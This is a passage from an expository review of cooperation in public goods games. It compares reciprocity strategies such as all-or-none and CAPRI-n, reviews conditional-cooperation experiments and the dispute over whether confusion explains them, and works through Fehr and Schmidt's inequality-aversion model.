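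In another simulation, one player kept a fixed strategy while the rest of its group adapted by choosing among the same five strategies. In small groups, a fixed player who reciprocated led the others towards cooperation, whether it was extortionate, proportional or generous, and the proportional player did best for itself. In groups of eight, the fixed player's strategy hardly affected what the others adopted, except that an unconditional cooperator encouraged them to free-ride.

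### The all-or-none rule

A player using the all-or-none rule cooperates if everyone cooperated or everyone defected in the last round, and defects otherwise. This was the most successful strategy in the simulations of Pinheiro and colleagues. In the two-player game, it is better known as win-stay, lose-shift.

Suppose everyone in a group uses the rule and has been cooperating, and then one player defects by mistake. That round is mixed, so everyone defects in the next one. They have then all acted alike, so they all cooperate in the second round after the mistake. Full defection therefore leads back to cooperation under this rule, whereas proportional tit-for-tat players can leave it only by mistake.

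The same two rounds show when a deliberate defection pays. A player who defects once saves c and loses its own share of the contribution, b/n, so it gains c − b/n. In the next round everyone defects and it loses the b − c that full cooperation would have brought. This loss counts only if another round follows, so the defection does not pay if

w(b − c) ≥ c − b/n.

With b = 2 and w = 0.9, this condition holds in groups of up to 20 and fails in larger ones. If the game never ends, w is 1 and the condition becomes b/c ≥ 2n/(n + 1), as Hilbe and colleagues give it. The benefit must then be at least 1.6 times the cost in a group of four and about twice the cost in a very large group. Players also have no reason to deviate after a mixed round. Someone who cooperates while everyone else defects loses c − b/n and keeps the round mixed, which delays the return to cooperation.

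If the benefit is too small for this, players can retaliate for longer. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, define a version in which a player cooperates only if everyone acted alike in each of the last K rounds. One defection then leads to K rounds of full defection, and in a game that never ends the rule is stable if K is at least (c − b/n)/(b − c). With b = 1.2 and four players, K has to be 4. They prove that the strategies in this family are essentially the only ones that keep cooperating after full cooperation, recover from any mistake within K rounds, and immediately retaliate for K rounds after a defection. A larger K makes the rule stable at lower benefits, but each mistake then reduces the group's payoff more.

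Mistakes also do more harm in larger groups, because any one player's mistake disrupts everyone and somebody is more likely to make one. When players make mistakes in 1% of their moves, all-or-none groups cooperate about 95% of the time with four players, 72% with 32 and 37% with 100. With 100 players, they cooperate less than groups using proportional tit-for-tat, which stay at 50%.

The players also respond badly to an unconditional cooperator. If a group of four contains one, the first mistake by any of the other three makes all three defect. The unconditional cooperator keeps contributing, so every later round is mixed, and the three go on defecting until the cooperator defects by mistake. Until then, they earn 0.5 points a round instead of 1. This stops unconditional cooperators from spreading by luck, as they did among generous players, but everyone in the group earns less.

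Hilbe and colleagues also ran simulations in which players could use any strategy based on the last round. Selection favoured the all-or-none rule at every group size they tried, up to about seven players, but less strongly in larger groups. Populations spent more than 20% of the time close to the rule in groups of fewer than five, but 12% in groups of seven. Average payoffs also fell as free-riding and extortion became more common. So a rule can be stable once everyone uses it and still become less common as groups grow.

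### Partners, rivals and friendly rivals

A permanent free-rider in an all-or-none group collects b(n − 1)/n every second round. In the rounds between, everyone defects, and then the others cooperate again. In a group of four, the free-rider earns about 7.9 points over the game, which is less than the 10 it would earn by cooperating but more than the 2.6 that each of the others gets.

Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, distinguish partner strategies from rival strategies. In the two-player game, a partner cooperates fully with itself despite rare mistakes and never lets the other player earn more than full cooperation would give. A rival never earns less than the other player in the long run. All-or-none is a partner if the benefit is high enough, but it is not a rival. Permanent defection and two-player tit-for-tat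 are both rivals but not partners. Tit-for-tat fails as a partner because mistakes set off retaliation.

A friendly rival is both at once. In a group, it must do at least as well as each other player, which is stricter than matching their average. Proportional tit-for-tat does not meet this requirement, as the earlier free-rider example showed.

If everyone uses a friendly rival strategy, nobody gains by switching to a different one. A player who switches cannot earn more than any of the others, so they earn the lowest payoff or tie for it. Because the group's total payoff cannot exceed n(b − c), the lowest payoff is at most b − c, which the player was already earning. The argument assumes an endless game with very rare mistakes, and it doesn't depend on the size of the group or the benefit.

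Few strategies both survive mistakes and resist exploitation. Murase and Baek report that none exist in the two-player game if players remember only the last round. If they remember two rounds, about one strategy in 8,000 qualifies, and with three rounds, about one in 2.6 million. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) describes a two-player strategy that qualifies and is simple enough to put into words, and mentions that an earlier two-player solution does not work directly with three players. When one player defects against another, the third may not be able to tell whether the defection corrects an earlier mistake or is an attack.

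Murase and Baek (2020), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, extended the five rules to groups of any size. A friendly rival needs to remember at least n rounds, and their strategy, CAPRI-n, uses 2n − 1: seven rounds for four players and 63 for 32. Each player counts how often everyone has defected since the last round of full cooperation, and then follows these rules:

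- **Cooperate** if everyone cooperated in the last round.
- **Accept** punishment by cooperating if nobody has defected more often than you have.
- **Punish** by defecting if somebody has.
- **Recover** by cooperating if full cooperation is too long ago to remember but all players except one cooperated in the last round.
- In all other cases, defect.

The first three rules apply only if no two players' defections over the remembered rounds differ by n or more.

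If one player defects by mistake, it has one defection and the others have none. In the next round it cooperates while the others defect, so everyone has one defection. Everyone cooperates again in the second round after the mistake, as under all-or-none, but here the player who erred gains no advantage over the others. In a group of four, it earns 1.5 points in the first round and −0.5 in the next, while the others earn 0.5 in both, so everyone finishes with 1 point. Under all-or-none, the player who erred finishes with 1.5 and the others with 0.5.

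The strategy needs a long memory because players can make further mistakes while cooperation is being restored. It can correct up to n − 1 of them even if they come every other round. To do this, it must remember 2(n − 1) rounds, plus the last round in which everyone cooperated. With an error rate of one in 10,000, Murase and Baek found full cooperation in 99.9% of rounds with two players, 99.7% with three and 97.8% with four.

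Murase and Baek conclude that the strategy solves the dilemma for any number of players, but this depends heavily on mistakes being rare and the game never ending. Once everyone is defecting and no longer remembers the last round in which everyone cooperated, the group recovers only if n − 1 players cooperate by mistake in the same round. The chance of this in any round is roughly n × e^(n−1), where e is the rate of mistakes. With four players and a 1% rate, recovery would take about 250,000 rounds. Murase and Baek note that a realistic rate of mistakes may limit how large the group can be.

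The evolutionary evidence for CAPRI-n is encouraging but narrow. In a test of five million random strategies with the same memory length, none was more likely to take over a population using the three-player version than a newcomer whose strategy had no effect on payoffs. The paper gives no proof that this holds for every strategy in groups of three or more. Against most opponents who remember only one round, CAPRI-n earns about as much as a permanent free-rider would, so it cooperates mainly with other CAPRI-n players.

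Long memory alone did not make friendly rivals dominant in Murase and Baek's two-player simulations. These strategies played only a minor role when everyone in the population could meet everyone else. They became dominant when players met only members of their own group but sometimes imitated outsiders, because players then had to avoid losing to others in their group, while groups whose members cooperated were more likely to be imitated. Players still met in pairs within these groups, so the result does not show what would happen in a public goods game.

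### Comparing the rules

The table compares the rules in a group of four. The second column describes a group in which everyone uses the rule and only one mistake occurs. The last two columns assume that three players use the rule and start by cooperating, while the fourth never contributes. Each player would earn 10 points if all four cooperated throughout.

| Rule | What a player must observe | After one mistake | Free-rider's total | Total for each of the others |
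|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, k = 2 | Number of others who cooperated | Cooperation continues | 15 | 5 |
| Threshold, k = 3 (strict) | Number of others who cooperated | Everyone stops for good | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Proportional tit-for-tat | Number of others who cooperated | Ends in full defection one time in four | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| Generous, σ = 0.8 | That number, and its own last action | Returns to full cooperation, after a varying delay | 8.6 | 2.9 |
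| All-or-none | Whether everyone acted alike | One round of full defection, then cooperation | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Friendly rival (CAPRI-4) | Each player's actions over the last seven rounds | The player who erred cooperates alone for one round, then all cooperate | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Every strategy except the friendly rival works when players see only the total in the pot. Contributions are all-or-nothing, so players can subtract their own to find how many others contributed. Of these strategies, only the generous and all-or-none rules both recover reliably from a mistake and make free-riding unprofitable. In a group of 32 with b = 2 and w = 0.9, the all-or-none rule fails to make free-riding unprofitable, and the generous rule succeeds only if it is made much less generous. The friendly rival gives the free-rider far less, but it needs a record of who did what.

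The last two columns show that the rules that leave the free-rider with the least also leave the other three players with the least, because these rules cannot punish one player alone. Strict retaliation is worthwhile if it deters a player from free-riding. But against someone who will never contribute, whatever the others do, the three contributors would have earned more by tolerating the free-riding.

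## Do people match what the rest of the group does?

Theorists wrote the rules compared so far, and people may not follow any of them. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) tested whether people match each other by adapting the strategy method to the public goods game. Many later experiments copy its design.

### The contribution table

Their groups had four members with 20 tokens each and m = 0.4. All participants read the instructions, correctly answered ten control questions about the payoffs, and then made two decisions without knowing anyone else's. One was an unconditional contribution from 0 to 20 tokens. For the other, they filled in a 21-row table with how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three members, rounded to a whole token.

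After everyone had finished, one participant threw a four-sided die to select the member of each group whose contribution would come from their table. The other three made their unconditional contributions. If those three had chosen 4, 6 and 8 tokens, the experimenters looked up the fourth member's entry for an average of 6. If that entry was 5, the pot held 23 tokens. Nobody knew in advance whose table would be used or which row would apply, so a careless entry anywhere could cost them money.

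A selfish participant should enter 0 in every row. The participants knew their groups would play only once, so Fischbacher and colleagues took rising entries as an unambiguous measure of a person's willingness to cooperate conditionally.

The 44 participants were Zurich undergraduates in subjects other than economics, and they earned about $21 on average. Twenty-two (50%) were conditional cooperators, whose entries rose with the others' average. Thirteen (30%) were free-riders, who entered 0 in every row. Six (14%) had hump-shaped curves, roughly matching the others' average up to 10 tokens and then giving less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

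Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others' average exactly in every row. Most of the rest tended to contribute less than that average, and 12% of all the conditional cooperators' entries were above it.

Conditional cooperators made unconditional contributions of 8.4 tokens on average and free-riders 2.0, broadly in line with their tables. The free-riders' contributions are slightly odd, because contributing leaves a selfish member worse off even if it draws a larger contribution from the member whose table counts. One extra token raises the average of the three unconditional contributions by a third of a token. If the fourth member matches that increase exactly, the contributor gets back another 0.13 tokens, which is less than the 0.6 lost by contributing.

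### How common matching is

Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. Experimenters had not always used the same criteria to sort people into types, so Thöni and Volk refined the definitions. Katuščák and Miklánek (2020), in *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games?*, set them out as follows:

- A conditional cooperator's entries never fall and rise at least once, or have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the others' average.
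- A free-rider enters 0 in every row.
- An unconditional cooperator enters the same positive amount in every row.
- A triangle cooperator's entries rise up to some point and then fall.
- Anyone else is "other".

A person who fits both the conditional and the triangle definitions counts as a conditional cooperator only if their entry in the last row is above the average of all their entries.

In the combined data, conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free-riding was frequent, but very few people consistently contributed more than a minimal amount whether or not the others did. *Conditional cooperation and group size* (Li and Noussair, 2023) reports that the share of conditional cooperators ranged from 40.7% to 77.6% across studies, with a mean of 61.7%. Herrmann and Thöni's 2009 replication in Russia found a share similar to the Swiss one but a different mix of the other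 types. FORRT's atlas entry on *Are people conditionally cooperative?* therefore lists the outcome as mixed.

These definitions depend on the direction of a person's response and barely on its size. Someone who contributes one token when the others put in all 20, and nothing otherwise, counts as a conditional cooperator. The matching slope is more informative about size. In Katuščák and Miklánek's own experiment, in which people had 10 tokens and m was 0.75, the average slope over all participants was 0.495, so people added about half a token when the others' average rose by one.

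People's responses also vary more than these types suggest. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, describe their earlier reanalysis of six studies, in which 551 participants had filled in 397 different tables. The only two tables that were at all common were all zeros and exact matching. When they grouped the tables by similarity, 38.8% of participants were "strong" conditional cooperators, who match the others one for one or very nearly.

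### Larger groups and different payoffs

Li and Noussair had 66 students at the University of Arizona fill in a table for each of three group sizes (two, four and eight), with no feedback until the end. The marginal return was 0.7 for every size.

| Players | Conditional cooperators | Free-riders | Hump-shaped | Average unconditional contribution (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 26% | 14% | 4.9 |
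| 4 | 48% | 18% | 14% | 6.8 |
| 8 | 48% | 17% | 20% | 7.2 |

The share of conditional cooperators barely changed (45% versus 48%, a difference of two people), and two thirds of the participants kept the same type throughout. Unconditional contributions rose with group size. Li and Noussair attribute this to conditional cooperators expecting more from the others in larger groups, rather than to a change in their willingness to cooperate.

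Because m stayed at 0.7, a token was worth 1.4 in total to a pair and 5.6 to a group of eight. This is the lighthouse case, in which larger groups get more out of each contribution. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would still match if a fixed benefit had to be divided among more of them. Groups of eight are also much smaller than the groups of 32 in which the theoretical strategies did poorly.

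Payoffs matter more, at least for individuals. *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gächter, Lee and Sefton, 2022) used a two-player game in which one player moves first and the other responds. If both cooperate, each gets 500 points. A second player who defects on a cooperator gets 600 or 800, depending on the version, and leaves the first player with between 20 and 180. The 138 participants, recruited online in the United States, stated their responses in advance for eight versions of the game. Only 13% cooperated conditionally in all eight, another 13% free-rode in all eight, and the other 74% changed their strategy at least once. Participants were less likely to cooperate conditionally when defecting would earn them more, and more likely to when it would leave the first player with less.

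A person can switch in this way without any change in what they care about. In Fehr and Schmidt's model of fairness, a person who is ahead of another player loses β points of satisfaction for each point of the lead. Suppose the second player can defect and leave the first with 180 points. If defecting earns the second player 600 points, 100 more than cooperating, they lead by 420, so defecting is worthwhile only if β is below 0.24. If it earns them 800, 300 more than cooperating, they lead by 620, so defecting is worthwhile only if β is below 0.48. Someone with a β of 0.3 would therefore cooperate in the first case and defect in the second.

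The same model predicts that matching in the public goods game will be more common when the marginal return, m, is high. If the other three members contribute equal amounts, someone who has given less can give up 1 − m tokens to cut their lead over each of them by one token, and will do so if β is greater than 1 − m. That requires a β above 0.6 when m is 0.4, but only above 0.25 when m is 0.75. The evidence for this prediction is weak. As Gächter and colleagues note, Thöni and Volk found similar shares of conditional cooperators in experiments with different marginal returns, though the participants also differed between experiments. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* also reports no significant rise in contributions when the marginal return is higher.

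Baader, Gächter and colleagues report the same effects of gain and loss in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, a 2022 working paper published in *Economic Theory* in February 2026. They point out that models in which people choose partly at random can also produce the pattern. So in a second study, they had people play 64 games each and estimated how randomly each person chose and how much weight that person gave to other people's payoffs. This weight was significantly positive for most people. They conclude that conditional cooperation is "not a fixed trait" and depends on the game's incentives as well as a person's preferences.

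### Does a person's type last?

The evidence that Gächter and colleagues review is mixed on whether people keep the same strategy over time. Volk and colleagues (2012) had people fill in contribution tables three times over five months. Half of them chose the same strategy every time, and 71% of that half were conditional cooperators. Muller and colleagues (2008) repeated the game five times and found that only 37% always chose the same strategy, although 69% of those who had cooperated conditionally in an earlier game did so again in the fifth. In two other experiments, conditional cooperation became less common with repetition. Two studies that compared different games found that people who cooperate conditionally in the sequential prisoner's dilemma also tend to do so in the public goods game.

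People's tables predict what they contribute in ordinary play moderately well. Even *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), which is critical of the method, reports that the two often correlate, with at least one exception in the literature. This supports using the tables to forecast behaviour, but it provides little evidence about motives, because someone who wrongly believes that matching earns the most money will match both in the table and in ordinary play.

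### People who match a computer

Ferraro and Vossler (2010) and Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) replaced the other members of the group with computers. Contributions then benefit no other person, so even participants who want to be fair or enjoy helping should contribute nothing, as a selfish player would. Yet in both studies about half the participants were conditional cooperators, much as in groups of people. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, the 2016 study, Burton-Chellew and colleagues also found that conditional cooperators were more likely than free-riders to misunderstand the game. They argue that people differ in how well they understand it, and that misunderstanding can look like cooperation.

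The most likely mistake is to think that the most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute. This is true in some games, such as a stag hunt, where joining the hunt is worthwhile only if the others join too. Someone who takes the public goods game for one of these will match the others in order to make money. But if three computers contribute 10 tokens on average, a player who matches them earns 26 tokens, and one who contributes nothing earns 32. The contribution table may also encourage the mistake, since players may assume that a form with 21 rows calls for different answers.

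These two studies had only 40 and 72 participants and compared them with people in earlier experiments. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* reports a much larger test at the University of Lausanne, in which the same 845 people filled in one table for a group of people and one for a group of computers. The instructions explained that the computers would contribute random amounts and that only the participant's own earnings were at stake. Participants also had to click a button confirming that they understood they were in a group with the computer only.

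| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free-riders | 10% | 17% |
| Exact matchers | 10% | 8% |
| Average entry (of 20 tokens) | 6.8 | 6.0 |

Of the participants, 65% cooperated conditionally with both people and computers. Only 7% cooperated conditionally with people but gave nothing to computers, as a fair-minded person who understood the game should. The order of the two tables made little difference. For 64 participants, the experimenters filled in the computer table with zeros beforehand. Leaving the zeros would have been easiest and most profitable, but 58% of these participants changed them to conditional contributions.

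The 7% figure comes from a very demanding test. Someone who matches people exactly but enters a single token for the computers fails it, as does someone who responds twice as strongly to people as to computers. The figure shows how few people separate the two completely, and it probably understates how many care whether they are playing with people or computers.

People might also match out of habit. Most of life rewards those who return favours, and the habit might carry over to a game with computer players. The 2022 paper considers this possibility but argues that the habit could equally well be misapplied in a game played once with strangers, so the strategy method would still not measure preferences accurately. That seems right as a criticism of the method. But a habit of matching is different from a mistake about the payoffs, because people would take the habit into real groups, whereas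 they might stop making the mistake once they had learned how the game works.

### Whether better instructions remove the effect

If confusion causes people to match computers, then people who understand the game should stop doing so. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to ensure that participants understood the game by requiring them to answer every quiz question correctly before starting. By their measure, no more than 4% misunderstood it afterwards. The mix of player types differed significantly depending on whether participants played with people or computers, and participants contributed more when playing with people. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences matter more than confusion when people play with people. They suggest that contributions to computers may come from social norms.

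Two critical letters followed within months. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point to a second question, which Wang and colleagues had taken from the 2016 study. Participants had to say whether the contribution that earns a player the most in any one round depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, but 74% of the participants got this wrong even after passing the quiz.

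Wang and colleagues had measured understanding with a different question. They told participants the others' total contribution and asked how much to contribute for the highest personal gain. They considered the 2016 question not directly relevant. Strømland and colleagues reply that it detects a separate error, the belief that one's own contribution can influence what the others do in the same round. Some of the 74% may have misread an abstract question, but it is hard to believe that most did. Strømland and colleagues also cite an experiment by Fosgaard and colleagues in which about 40% of the 2,042 participants failed a question similar to Wang's, even though they too had passed a quiz. The mix of types in that experiment depended substantially on whether people were confused.

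In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) object that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with the usual, shorter instructions, so they could not show that the longer quiz made a difference. The two add that participants still cooperated substantially with the computers. Wang and colleagues maintain, in separate replies to them and to Strømland and colleagues, that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

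The critics make the stronger case about how common confusion is. But Wang and colleagues' participants treated people and computers differently, and confusion about the payoffs doesn't obviously explain that difference.

Researchers also disagree about why contributions fall in repeated games. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* attributes the fall mainly to confused players who learn from their earnings. But *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber, 2012) found that simple learning could not produce the usual pattern.

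### Matching only when it helps

Fallucchi and colleagues looked for confusion differently, by changing the game so that thoughtless matching would sometimes hurt everyone. Their participants filled in tables for the standard game and for three others in which a selfish player should contribute something. In the simplest, a player earns the most by contributing 7 of the 20 tokens, whatever the others do.

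Suppose the other three players contribute 2 tokens each. By the payoff formula, a player earns £14.72 by matching them and £15.47 by contributing 7. Matching also costs each of the others £2 compared with contributing 7. Neither a selfish person nor a generous one has any reason to match, so only someone following the rule blindly would do it. If the others contribute 15 each, matching costs the player £1.92 compared with contributing 7 but earns each of the others an extra £3.20, so a person might well match out of fairness.

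About a quarter of the participants were strong conditional cooperators in the standard game. In the other games, most of these people matched others' contributions one for one when doing so raised the group's earnings, and switched to the most profitable contribution when matching would have left everyone worse off. Confusion doesn't easily explain this. Someone who contributes 7 when others give little has found the selfish optimum. That optimum is still 7 when others give a lot, yet the same person then contributes more. Fallucchi and colleagues think these people follow a social norm of cooperation, which fits the data better than inequality aversion or the pleasure of giving.

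Their result covers only people who match almost exactly. Weak conditional cooperators, who give roughly half of what the others give, may have quite different reasons for giving what they do. Someone who is unsure what the table is for might also answer "about half".

### Taking the motives away one at a time

Katuščák and Miklánek tried to measure how much each motive contributes. They had 191 students in Prague spend three minutes with a simulator that showed everyone's earnings for any combination of contributions. The students then filled in four contribution tables, in varying order. All the group members were people who benefited from contributions, so nobody could wonder who received the computers' earnings. The number that participants responded to had a different meaning in each table.

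| The number in the table | Matching slope | Conditional cooperators | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average that the other members chose to contribute | 0.495 | 57.6% | 12.0% |
| The average that three outsiders chose, which the other members then had to contribute | 0.492 | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| The average that a computer picked at random for the other members to contribute | 0.440 | 52.9% | 15.2% |
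| The average of three random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution | 0.322 | 40.8% | 19.4% |

Reciprocity, in the sense of returning a kindness, applies only if the other members chose their own contributions, but taking that choice away from them left the slope almost unchanged. Conformity applies only if a person made the choice, and having a computer make it instead lowered the slope by 0.052, a borderline significant drop. Inequality aversion still applies when a computer chooses, because the other members still end up with less than someone who contributes less than they do. It stops applying when the number is unrelated to their contributions, and that change lowered the slope by a further 0.118.

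People still contributed more when a random number was higher, with a slope of 0.322, although the number gave no information about the others. Katuščák and Miklánek attributed this to confusion and to anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a decision, but did not try to separate the two.

Giving hardly changed. Averaged over all the rows, participants contributed 3.9 of their 10 tokens when the number was the others' own average and 3.7 when it was random. The experiment shows that much of the link between a participant's contribution and the others' would exist even if the others' contributions didn't matter. It doesn't show that giving was a mistake, because other people benefited in both cases.

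Katuščák and Miklánek review earlier attempts to separate the motives, and some of the results conflict. Bardsley and Sausgruber (2005) attributed two thirds of the effect to reciprocity and one third to conformity, but they did not isolate inequality aversion or confusion, which may account for some of what they counted as reciprocity. Cappelletti, Güth and Ploner (2011) found that anchoring and inequality aversion mattered about equally and that reciprocity had only a small effect.

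### How much of the matching is social

In Katuščák and Miklánek's data, confusion and anchoring can account for 65% of the matching slope. With a standard error of 6 points, the plausible range is about 53% to 77%. Inequality aversion accounts for 24%, conformity for 10% and reciprocity for less than 1%, so these three social motives together explain about a third.

Counting people instead suggests that less of the conditional cooperation in the Lausanne experiment was social. Of the 638 participants who cooperated conditionally with people, 550 (86%) did the same with computers, and only 61 (10%) gave the computers nothing. Fallucchi and colleagues' evidence suggests a larger social part. If most of a quarter of all participants match deliberately, they make up between an eighth and a quarter of everyone. That would be 20% to 40% of conditional cooperators where these are 62% of participants,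 as in the average study. These figures come from different samples and measure different things, but a third is a reasonable estimate of the social part of conditional cooperation, with 10% and 40% as rough limits.

The estimate could be too high or too low, because Katuščák and Miklánek's subtraction assumes that the motives add up. A person who would match others out of fairness might follow the random number only because they have nothing better to go on, in which case the 65% is too high. But a confused person might copy others because they seem to know what they are doing, and then some of the 10% for conformity would also be confusion.

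Reciprocity, the motive closest to tit-for-tat, explains an estimated 0.5% of the matching, with a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. Even two standard errors above that estimate, its share would be only about a tenth. This result applies to strangers who meet once and fill in a form, not to players who expect to meet the same group again.

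## Why does cooperation depend on expecting the whole group to cooperate?

If about a third of the matching in contribution tables is social, some people do want to give roughly what others give. The tables showed them how much others gave, but in an ordinary group each member has to guess what the others will give, while the others are guessing too.

Most of that third came from inequality aversion, and the best-known model of it is the one that Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed. A player's satisfaction is

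own payoff − α × (average shortfall behind the others) − β × (average lead over the others).

Both averages are taken over all n − 1 other players, and anyone who is not ahead (or not behind) counts as zero. The parameter α measures how much a player dislikes earning less than others, and β measures how much it dislikes earning more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, because people mind being behind more than being ahead. They also assume that β is between 0 and 1, so players don't enjoy being ahead but wouldn't throw away a token just to reduce their lead.

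Unless otherwise noted, the examples use four players with 20 tokens each and m = 0.4, and calculations without a named source are original.

### From a dilemma to a coordination game

Take a player with α = 1 and β = 0.8, who can contribute everything or nothing. The table gives its satisfaction in tokens.

| Others who contribute everything | If the player contributes | If the player keeps its tokens |
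|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 28 |
| 2 | 17.3 | 25.3 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 22.7 |
| 0 | −12 | 20 |

In the top row, keeping the tokens earns the player 44 instead of 32, but it also puts the player 20 ahead of each of the others, which reduces its satisfaction by 0.8 × 20 = 16 points. That leaves 28, so the player prefers to contribute. In every other row, it prefers to keep its tokens.

If all four players are like this, the game is no longer a dilemma for them. Everyone contributing and nobody contributing are both equilibria, meaning that no player can do better by changing its own choice alone. If players can contribute any amount from 0 to 20, every common level in that range is an equilibrium. The players all prefer the highest one, but they can't tell from that preference alone whether the others will choose it.

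One of the two possible mistakes is also much worse than the other. A player who keeps its tokens when the other three contribute loses 4 points of satisfaction compared with contributing, while a player who contributes when nobody else does loses 32 compared with keeping them. Someone who cares about fairness may therefore free-ride out of caution, and an observer couldn't distinguish them from someone who doesn't care about it.

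### How many free-riders a contributor will put up with

Suppose k of the others contribute nothing and the rest contribute as much as the player does. If the player cuts its contribution by one token, three things change:

- It saves 1 − m.
- It ends up one token less far behind each free-rider, which is worth α × k/(n − 1).
- It moves one token ahead of each remaining contributor, which costs β × (1 − k/(n − 1)).

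The player keeps contributing if the cost in the last line is greater than the two gains together. Rearranged, that gives Fehr and Schmidt's condition:

k/(n − 1) < (m + β − 1)/(α + β).

Every contributor has to meet this condition. Anyone whose β is below 1 − m contributes nothing, no matter what the others do, so k has to include all such players.

The right-hand side is always less than m/2. Since α is at least β, the denominator is at least 2β, so the fraction is at most (m + β − 1)/(2β). This bound grows with β and would reach m/2 only at β = 1, which the model excludes. Fehr and Schmidt state the same limit and prove a slightly stronger result. If the share of free-riders is above m/2, the only equilibrium is the one in which nobody contributes, which also rules out equilibria with unequal contributions.

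With m = 0.4, the limit is 20% of the other members. In a group of four, one free-rider is a third of the other members each cooperator faces, so one known free-rider ends cooperation, however fair-minded the other three are. The group would need at least seven members before anyone could tolerate one free-rider.

Even that assumes m stays at 0.4 as the group grows. If the total return on a token, n × m, is fixed instead, the limit on k is m(n − 1)/2, which is always less than half of n × m. So if a contributed token returns two tokens or fewer in total, no group of any size can sustain cooperation with even one known free-rider. The standard four-player game has a total return of 1.6, well short of what is needed.

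People with a high α, who most resent being exploited, are the hardest to keep contributing, because withdrawing their contributions is their only possible response in the game.

### How sure a player has to be

Fehr and Schmidt's condition assumes that players know how many free-riders there are, but it also works as a condition on beliefs. In the table above, each additional contributor among the others raises the value of contributing, relative to not contributing, by the same 12 points, so only the expected number of contributors matters. The player should contribute if it expects more than 2.67 of the other three (89%) to contribute. If it is certain that two of them will, it needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the third will too.

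The required percentage is 1 minus the right-hand side of the condition. The second and third rows below use preferences that Fehr and Schmidt assume for part of the population.

| Preferences | m = 0.4 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0.8 | 89% | 83% | 69% |
| α = 1, β = 0.6 | 100% | 94% | 78% |
| α = 4, β = 0.6 | 100% | 98% | 92% |
| Lowest the model allows | 80% | 75% | 63% |

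(At m = 0.4, a player with β = 0.6 is merely indifferent even when certain that everyone will contribute.)

Strict tit-for-tat needed a larger share of reciprocators as groups grew, because a single free-rider ended cooperation. With inequality-averse players, the required percentage doesn't depend on group size as long as m stays the same. It is high even with four players, because an inequality-averse player, who may be playing only once, doesn't want to end up with less than the others. A strict tit-for-tat player, by contrast, hopes to influence later rounds.

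Real groups fall well short of these percentages. In the Zurich experiment that introduced the contribution table, 30% of participants were free-riders. With m at 0.4, a player who knew that figure should contribute nothing under any preferences the model allows. The conditional cooperators still gave 8.4 of their 20 tokens. They may have been too optimistic about the others, had motives the model leaves out, or been confused about the payoffs.

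Fehr and Schmidt checked the model against the last rounds of earlier experiments, when players could no longer influence what others did later. They estimated from bargaining experiments that 40% of people have a β of 0.6 and the rest 0.25 or less. In a typical game with four players and m = 0.5, contributing requires a β above 0.5, so the chance that all four players have a high enough β is 0.4⁴, or 2.56%. The model therefore predicts that almost every group will fail to cooperate, and 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the final round.

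They add that one free-rider is enough to rule out cooperation in all of these experiments except those with groups of ten. The groups of four with m = 0.75 are also an exception by their own limit, because one free-rider is 33% of the others and the limit is 37.5%. This exception makes little practical difference, since a player with a β of 0.6 could tolerate free-riding by at most 29% of the others.

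The 73% figure is decent evidence that the model isn't badly wrong about how groups end up playing, but weak evidence for the model over its rivals, because purely selfish people who needed a few rounds to understand the game would end up playing the same way. Fehr and Schmidt also say that the model can't explain how play changes over time.

### Do expectations actually change what people give?

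A correlation between what people expect others to contribute and what they contribute themselves is hard to interpret. People who intend to contribute may assume that others are like them, or may report high expectations to justify themselves. Two studies avoid this problem in different ways.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, measured preferences separately from beliefs. Each participant took part in two experiments, in an order that varied between participants. In one, they filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the others. In the other, they played the game repeatedly and said what they expected others to contribute. Together, a person's stated preferences and beliefs predict their contribution. For example, someone who would give 6 tokens if the others averaged 10, and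 who expects them to average 10, would be predicted to give 6. This made it possible to separate how much of any fall in contributions came from people expecting less of others, and how much from their willingness to give less than they expected others to give.

Bechtel and Scheve (2017), in *Who Cooperates?*, ran a public goods game within representative surveys of 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. They led different participants to expect different levels of cooperation from the others. People who expected more cooperation contributed significantly more. Almost half the population followed a conditionally cooperative strategy, and these people were on average richer, younger and better educated than the rest.

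This is the best evidence that expectations cause contributions, and it doesn't rely on student participants. But in a sample of 8,500, even a modest effect can be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't mean that raising expectations would restore cooperation in a failing group. The result also doesn't identify the motive, because confused participants could respond to the treatment too.

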